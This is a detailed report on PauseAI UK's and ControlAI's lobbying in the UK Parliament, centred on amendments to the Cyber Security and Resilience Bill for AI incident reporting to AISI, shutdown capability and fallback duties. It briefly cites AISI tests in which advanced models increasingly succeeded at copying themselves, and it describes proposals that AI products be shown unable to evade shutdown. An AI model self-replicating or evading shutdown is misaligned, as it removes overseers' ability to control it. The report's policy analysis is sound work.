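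Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker who supports the group and wants it funded, asked Miller how realistic this was. He guessed that PauseAI UK had five to ten dedicated volunteers and calculated that it would need more than ten doublings to reach 10,000. That would take about six years if volunteer numbers doubled every seven months, the growth rate PauseAI UK reported for its protests.

Miller estimated that, with its existing staff and funding, the group had about a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as profoundly as the industrial revolution did. With ten staff, he thought the chance would be around 50%. He also relaxed the definition of a dedicated volunteer to someone who gives five hours a month, including time at protests and other events.

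Starting from Miller's 100 reliable participants, the group would need between six and seven doublings, or just under four years at the same rate. But that rate is for protest attendance, and joining a march is easier than lobbying an MP. Miller said nobody should take seven months seriously as a specific number. His two probabilities are also guesses, and the more hopeful one assumes money that the group does not have. In an appeal still open in July, PauseAI UK reported having enough left for about three months of minimum spending.

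The Big Ask, Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law, gives some idea of what constituents can achieve in much larger numbers. After it launched in 2005, around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, or roughly 300 per constituency. According to lgonza, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion in support, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. Friends of the Earth also had well over 100 staff and a coalition of more than 100 organisations, and most people already accepted that climate change was a problem. PauseAI UK would have a twentieth as many people even if it reached its target, although it would expect far more from each of them than a letter.

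### ControlAI's paid advocates

ControlAI relies mainly on its own staff to brief politicians. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed its statement, which describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff worked on the British parliamentary campaign, and they had held more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians they met who had not already given their support, about 48.5% signed afterwards. A year earlier, García Martínez had reported winning over one in three of those she met.

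The 48.5% rate excludes people who signed without a meeting or before one had started. If all 160 meetings had been with different uncommitted politicians, that rate would produce about 78 signatures, so about 45 of the 125 signatories probably signed in other ways. The figures come largely from ControlAI. Both lgonza and the co-author disclose a conflict of interest, as they belong to Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff founded. They count 16 months from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, which would make it 20 months.

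Comparing ControlAI's 125 signatures with PauseAI UK's 63 would be misleading. ControlAI adds names to one statement indefinitely, whereas PauseAI UK gathered its 63 for the Hassabis letter, which was published on a single day. ControlAI's supporters endorse regulation of a whole industry, while the letter's signatories criticised one company's conduct. PauseAI UK's few staff also organise marches and conferences, and Miller is studying for a doctorate as well.

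The closest match to PauseAI UK's method is ControlAI's email campaign, which gained five to ten supporters from 10,000 emails. PauseAI UK may have done better with the Hassabis letter, which 14 MPs signed, but it has not published how many emails its volunteers sent or how many of the 14 signed in response to one.

The two groups' supporters also overlap. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, and the peers Beeban Kidron and Des Browne signed both the Hassabis letter and ControlAI's statement. Dodds backed ControlAI before she backed the liability bill. One group's earlier work may therefore have helped the other get signatures.

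## How PauseAI UK tries to change debates and bills

In the autumn of 2025, PauseAI UK began looking for members of Parliament who would make its arguments in debates or table its wording as amendments, because signatures on an open letter do not change a bill.

In October PauseAI UK held a screening in Parliament of Michaël Trazzi's documentary about SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans and keep the ability to shut those models down. California's governor vetoed the bill in 2024. The group wanted to show members what a British AI bill might contain and how hard AI companies would fight it. Miller recalls an audience of two MPs, one peer, and four or five parliamentary staff. The following January the group wrote its summary of AI safety laws for British politicians. There is no public evidence linking either effort to the MPs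 who later helped the group.

### The debate of 10 December 2025

The group had more success with a Westminster Hall debate on AI safety, which it proposed and helped to organise. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, secured the debate. Beforehand, PauseAI UK sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches.

Miller believes three MPs used the group's notes: Mohamed, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and Shockat Adam, another independent. None of them sits on the government benches. Hansard records what MPs say but not who wrote it, so only someone with the drafts could check. Several of the speakers had signed the letter to Google DeepMind that summer and may have needed little persuading.

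The debate mattered mostly because two MPs stayed in contact with the group afterwards. Mohamed asked for its suggestions when he was due to put oral questions to ministers, and he tabled one of its proposals as a set of amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Lake tabled nothing for the group but kept answering its messages. At the bill's second reading on 6 January 2026, he asked about emergency powers to shut down AI in critical infrastructure.

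PauseAI UK cited Lake's question in its written evidence on the bill later that month. It also quoted Oliver Dowden, a Conservative former deputy prime minister, on cyber-attacks by AI agents, and Chi Onwurah on kill switches in Chinese technology. Quoting MPs is a sensible way to write for a committee, because it shows members that colleagues from other parties have already raised the problem.

### Seven gaps in the cyber bill

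The bill updates 2018 regulations on the security of essential services, so an amendment to pause frontier AI would have been far outside its scope. PauseAI UK therefore mentioned its support for a pause only when introducing itself, and argued that AI makes essential services less reliable in ways the bill does not address. The group named seven gaps in the bill and drafted a legal remedy for each.

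| Gap | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Operators need not report a new kind of AI failure if its effects are small | Make novelty a factor in deciding which incidents are significant |
| AISI receives no incident reports | Send it the technical details within 72 hours |
| Ministers may wait five years between reports on how the law is working | Report every two years, and sooner if AI capabilities jump |
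| Guidance on securing AI systems is voluntary | Make ministers consider a statutory code, and explain any refusal |
| Operators may be unable to switch off a faulty AI system, or to manage without it | Require a means of shutdown and a fallback |
| Regulators can designate a company a "critical supplier" without giving it any duties | Set minimum duties on security and incident reporting |
| Most of the public sector is outside the bill | Make ministers report on its cyber security too |

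The group thought incident reporting and shutdown the most urgent, and shutdown the most important of all.

Its reasoning starts from how software fails. When a conventional program goes wrong, an engineer can trace the fault through instructions that somebody wrote. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from training, so the cause may be a statistical pattern that nobody specified or reviewed. The same fault can then go unnoticed in every other organisation that uses the system.

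The argument is plausible, but the evidence is thin. PauseAI UK described no case of a machine-learning system failing in British infrastructure. Its main example of a mass failure was the CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million computers, and the group acknowledged that this was an ordinary coding error. Its figures on AI capabilities come from AISI's tests of advanced models, whose success rate at copying themselves rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025, but a water company is more likely to use a much narrower system.

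### How a failure would reach AISI

Suppose an electricity network uses a machine-learning system to move load between substations. During an unusual cold spell, the system misreads its sensors and starts to disconnect a healthy line. An engineer overrides it within ten minutes, and nobody loses power.

Under the bill, the network would judge the incident by the extent of the disruption, the number of users affected, the duration, the area affected, and any compromise of data. It would probably conclude that it had nothing to report, so another network using the same system would get no warning.

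Under PauseAI UK's wording, another factor is whether the incident involved "failure modes not previously observed in the relevant sector" and a machine-learning system played a material part. The factor applies even if someone prevented the harm. The network would now have a reason to report, and would have to describe the system and what it did. It would send a first notice within 24 hours and a full one within 72, with copies to the national team that handles cyber incidents. That team would then have 72 hours to pass the relevant technical information to AISI. If those hours run from the first notice, AISI would have the information within four days of the network discovering the problem.

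The purpose of the scheme is for AISI to compare the failure with others and warn other operators, but the amendment does not oblige it to warn anyone. A reluctant operator could also argue that it need not report a failure that an engineer caught in time, because the factors help decide whether an incident's *impact* is significant, and such a failure has almost none. An operator would also have to know what had gone wrong elsewhere in its sector before it could call a failure new. PauseAI UK expected regulators to keep a shared register of known failures and told operators to report if in doubt, but its amendment did not create the register.

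### The committee debate of 5 February 2026

TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) shows that the eight amendments Mohamed tabled follow PauseAI UK's draft almost word for word. Amendments 1, 5 and 7 add the novelty factor for operators of essential services, digital service providers, and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Amendments 2, 4, 6 and 8 require incident reports to describe any machine-learning system involved. Amendment 9 contains the 72-hour duty.

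One of the differences is an improvement. PauseAI UK's text would have sent the information to whatever body the secretary of state designated, whereas amendment 9 names AISI or its successor. The other difference is that PauseAI UK had rewritten the definition of a data centre incident to include the novelty factor, and the amendments left that out. Little was lost, because by the time the bill reached the Lords, its definition included incidents that "could have had" a significant impact, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). PauseAI UK's definition lacked those words, which might have made it harder to cover near misses.

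Any MP can table an amendment for a Public Bill Committee, but only a member of the committee can move it. Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow minister, moved Mohamed's amendments. He told the committee that he had not discussed them with Mohamed. He took their purpose to be collecting data on attackers who use AI, and talked about hacking kits, bots and deepfakes. PauseAI UK's evidence, which Parliament had published two days earlier, was mainly about a system inside a power station or hospital going wrong with no attacker involved, but nobody put that case to the minister.

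Kanishka Narayan replied that he understood the amendments but did not support them. He said the bill was "technology-agnostic" and named no particular source of risk for reporting purposes, so singling out AI would give it undue priority. He added that the government was dealing with AI risks mainly at the point of use, and also through AISI. Spencer withdrew the amendment he had moved, and the committee did not vote.

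Narayan's answer somewhat weakens the case for the novelty factor, because a strange new failure in conventional software could be just as worth knowing about, and the amendments would not have covered it. But the drafters could have met this objection by deleting the reference to machine learning and covering every failure new to a sector.

It is a poor answer to amendment 9, because sending reports of AI failures to the government's AI specialists does not make those reports more important than others. If ministers rely on AISI to manage these risks, as Narayan said, they have a reason to let it see the reports.

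PauseAI UK might have got a fuller answer by briefing Spencer. A committee member who understood the proposal could have asked Narayan why AISI should not receive the reports. After the amendments were tabled, Miller said PauseAI UK was asking several MPs to co-sign them, which would have shown wider support.

### Shutdown and fallback

Clause 43 of the bill lets ministers order an operator to disable equipment that threatens national security. PauseAI UK objected that nothing requires the operator to be able to do so. An operator might also be afraid to try. If a hospital cannot function without an AI system that has begun to behave oddly, its managers may leave it running because switching it off would do immediate and visible harm.

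PauseAI UK's amendment to clause 29 would have dealt with both problems. Operators would have to decide which functions must continue, and keep a basic way of running them without the AI system. They would also need a reliable way to disable or isolate the system, and would have to test these arrangements periodically and send the results to the regulator. For members who thought this went too far, PauseAI UK suggested official guidance within a year, followed by regulations if the guidance proved insufficient.

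No MP or peer appears to have tabled these duties. Miller said that Mohamed had tabled one of the group's proposals, the one on incidents, and the Lords list up to 26 August contains no amendment to clause 29 itself. The proposal that PauseAI UK ranked highest therefore seems to have had no debate. It was also harder to win support for, because reporting a failure means some paperwork for an operator, while a working fallback can mean paying for staff and equipment that may never be needed.

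### New clause 12

A different shutdown proposal, part of ControlAI's campaign, did reach the Commons. Alex Sobel tabled it for the report stage as new clause 12, which was drafted with ControlAI. It would have allowed regulations giving the secretary of state "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems they run, in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) lists 11 other sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, Lake and Mohamed. The clause is easy to mistake for PauseAI UK's work because Lake and Mohamed sponsored it.

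The two proposals overlap in one place. New clause 12 would have made data centre operators install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order and practise using it, which is close to what PauseAI UK wanted from operators of essential services. But a minister facing a catastrophe would make the decision, rather than an engineer who notices something unusual during routine work. New clause 12 also contained no fallback duty, so if hospitals depended on the data centre, closing it could cause the blackout that PauseAI UK had warned about.

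Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the clause among those before MPs on 16 June. It did not enter the bill, which had its third reading the same day. The government had a comfortable majority that day. MPs rejected a proposal for a strategy on reliance on foreign technology by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

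### The bill in the Lords

The Lords gave the bill a second reading on 14 July and began its committee stage on 1 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. By late August, after the Hugging Face attack, peers had tabled AI amendments far more ambitious than Mohamed's.

The Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones, the crossbencher Beeban Kidron and the Conservative Dido Harding revived the last-resort power. Their version also placed duties on companies that deploy AI on a large scale. The press called it a kill switch. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported the objection that British firms also needed to rely less on foreign technology.

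The same three peers proposed "red lines" for AI products that count as digital services under the bill. A provider would have to show that its product could not evade shutdown or dangerously copy or improve itself, and AISI would have to approve the product before its release in Britain. This is much closer to PauseAI UK's main demand than anything in the group's own evidence. Clement-Jones separately proposed giving AISI power to inspect certain frontier systems and order their suspension. He also wanted ministers to report on the law every three years, while PauseAI UK had asked for a report every two years.

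Harding's new clause, which is worth comparing with Mohamed's amendments, would have required regulated organisations to report near misses within 72 hours, whatever technology was involved, so Narayan could not have called it a special rule for AI. It would have covered the electricity network's ten-minute fault, but the report would not have gone to AISI.

Unlike Mohamed's amendments, none of these repeats PauseAI UK's distinctive wording. Kidron had signed the group's letter to Google DeepMind, but that is not evidence that the group contributed to her amendments.

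Ministers kept AI vendors out of the bill's scope and chose to act through their customers. Kidron and Clement-Jones had tabled an amendment to add AI products to the digital services the bill regulates. The government's amendments, tabled by the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra, instead let the secretary of state order an essential service to stop using a vendor's product if it created a risk to national security. This applied to foreign vendors' products too, but only the customer had to obey, so a power company might have to switch off a model that its developer had no duty to fix.

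### The government's October clause

On 12 October the government moved towards some of the ideas it had turned down. Narayan told the Commons that ministers were considering how organisations could identify and report near misses, and how others could learn from AI incidents. Eight months earlier he had refused to mention AI in the reporting rules. The Hugging Face attack and Harding's new clause both came between that refusal and his October statement. The statement did not mention PauseAI UK or promise AISI the incident reports.

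The amendment followed a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way for the government to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring, with the details to follow in secondary legislation. Smith thought it went much further and could make the developer of a model used by an energy company or a data centre a critical supplier. Ministers could then order tests and inspections, and impose sanctions if the developer refused. That would reverse the summer's policy of leaving vendors alone.

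Smith, who opposes the clause, complained that it arrived at the last stage when members could make substantial changes, and that Monday 26 October would likely be the only real chance to examine it. Her complaint is fair, and supporters of regulation had as little time as opponents. She also cited research finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, against 11% in the European Union. This supports her worry that regulation can reduce a country's access to new models, but Britain's own delays could not have been caused by a British frontier AI law, because it had none.

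By 24 November the bill was back in the Commons, where MPs were considering the Lords' changes. They rejected an amendment to one of those changes by 278 votes to 93, with 86 Conservatives and no Labour MPs voting in favour, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026). The government has promised to consult industry on the secondary legislation for the AI clause, and PauseAI UK could use that consultation to ask again that AISI receive the reports.
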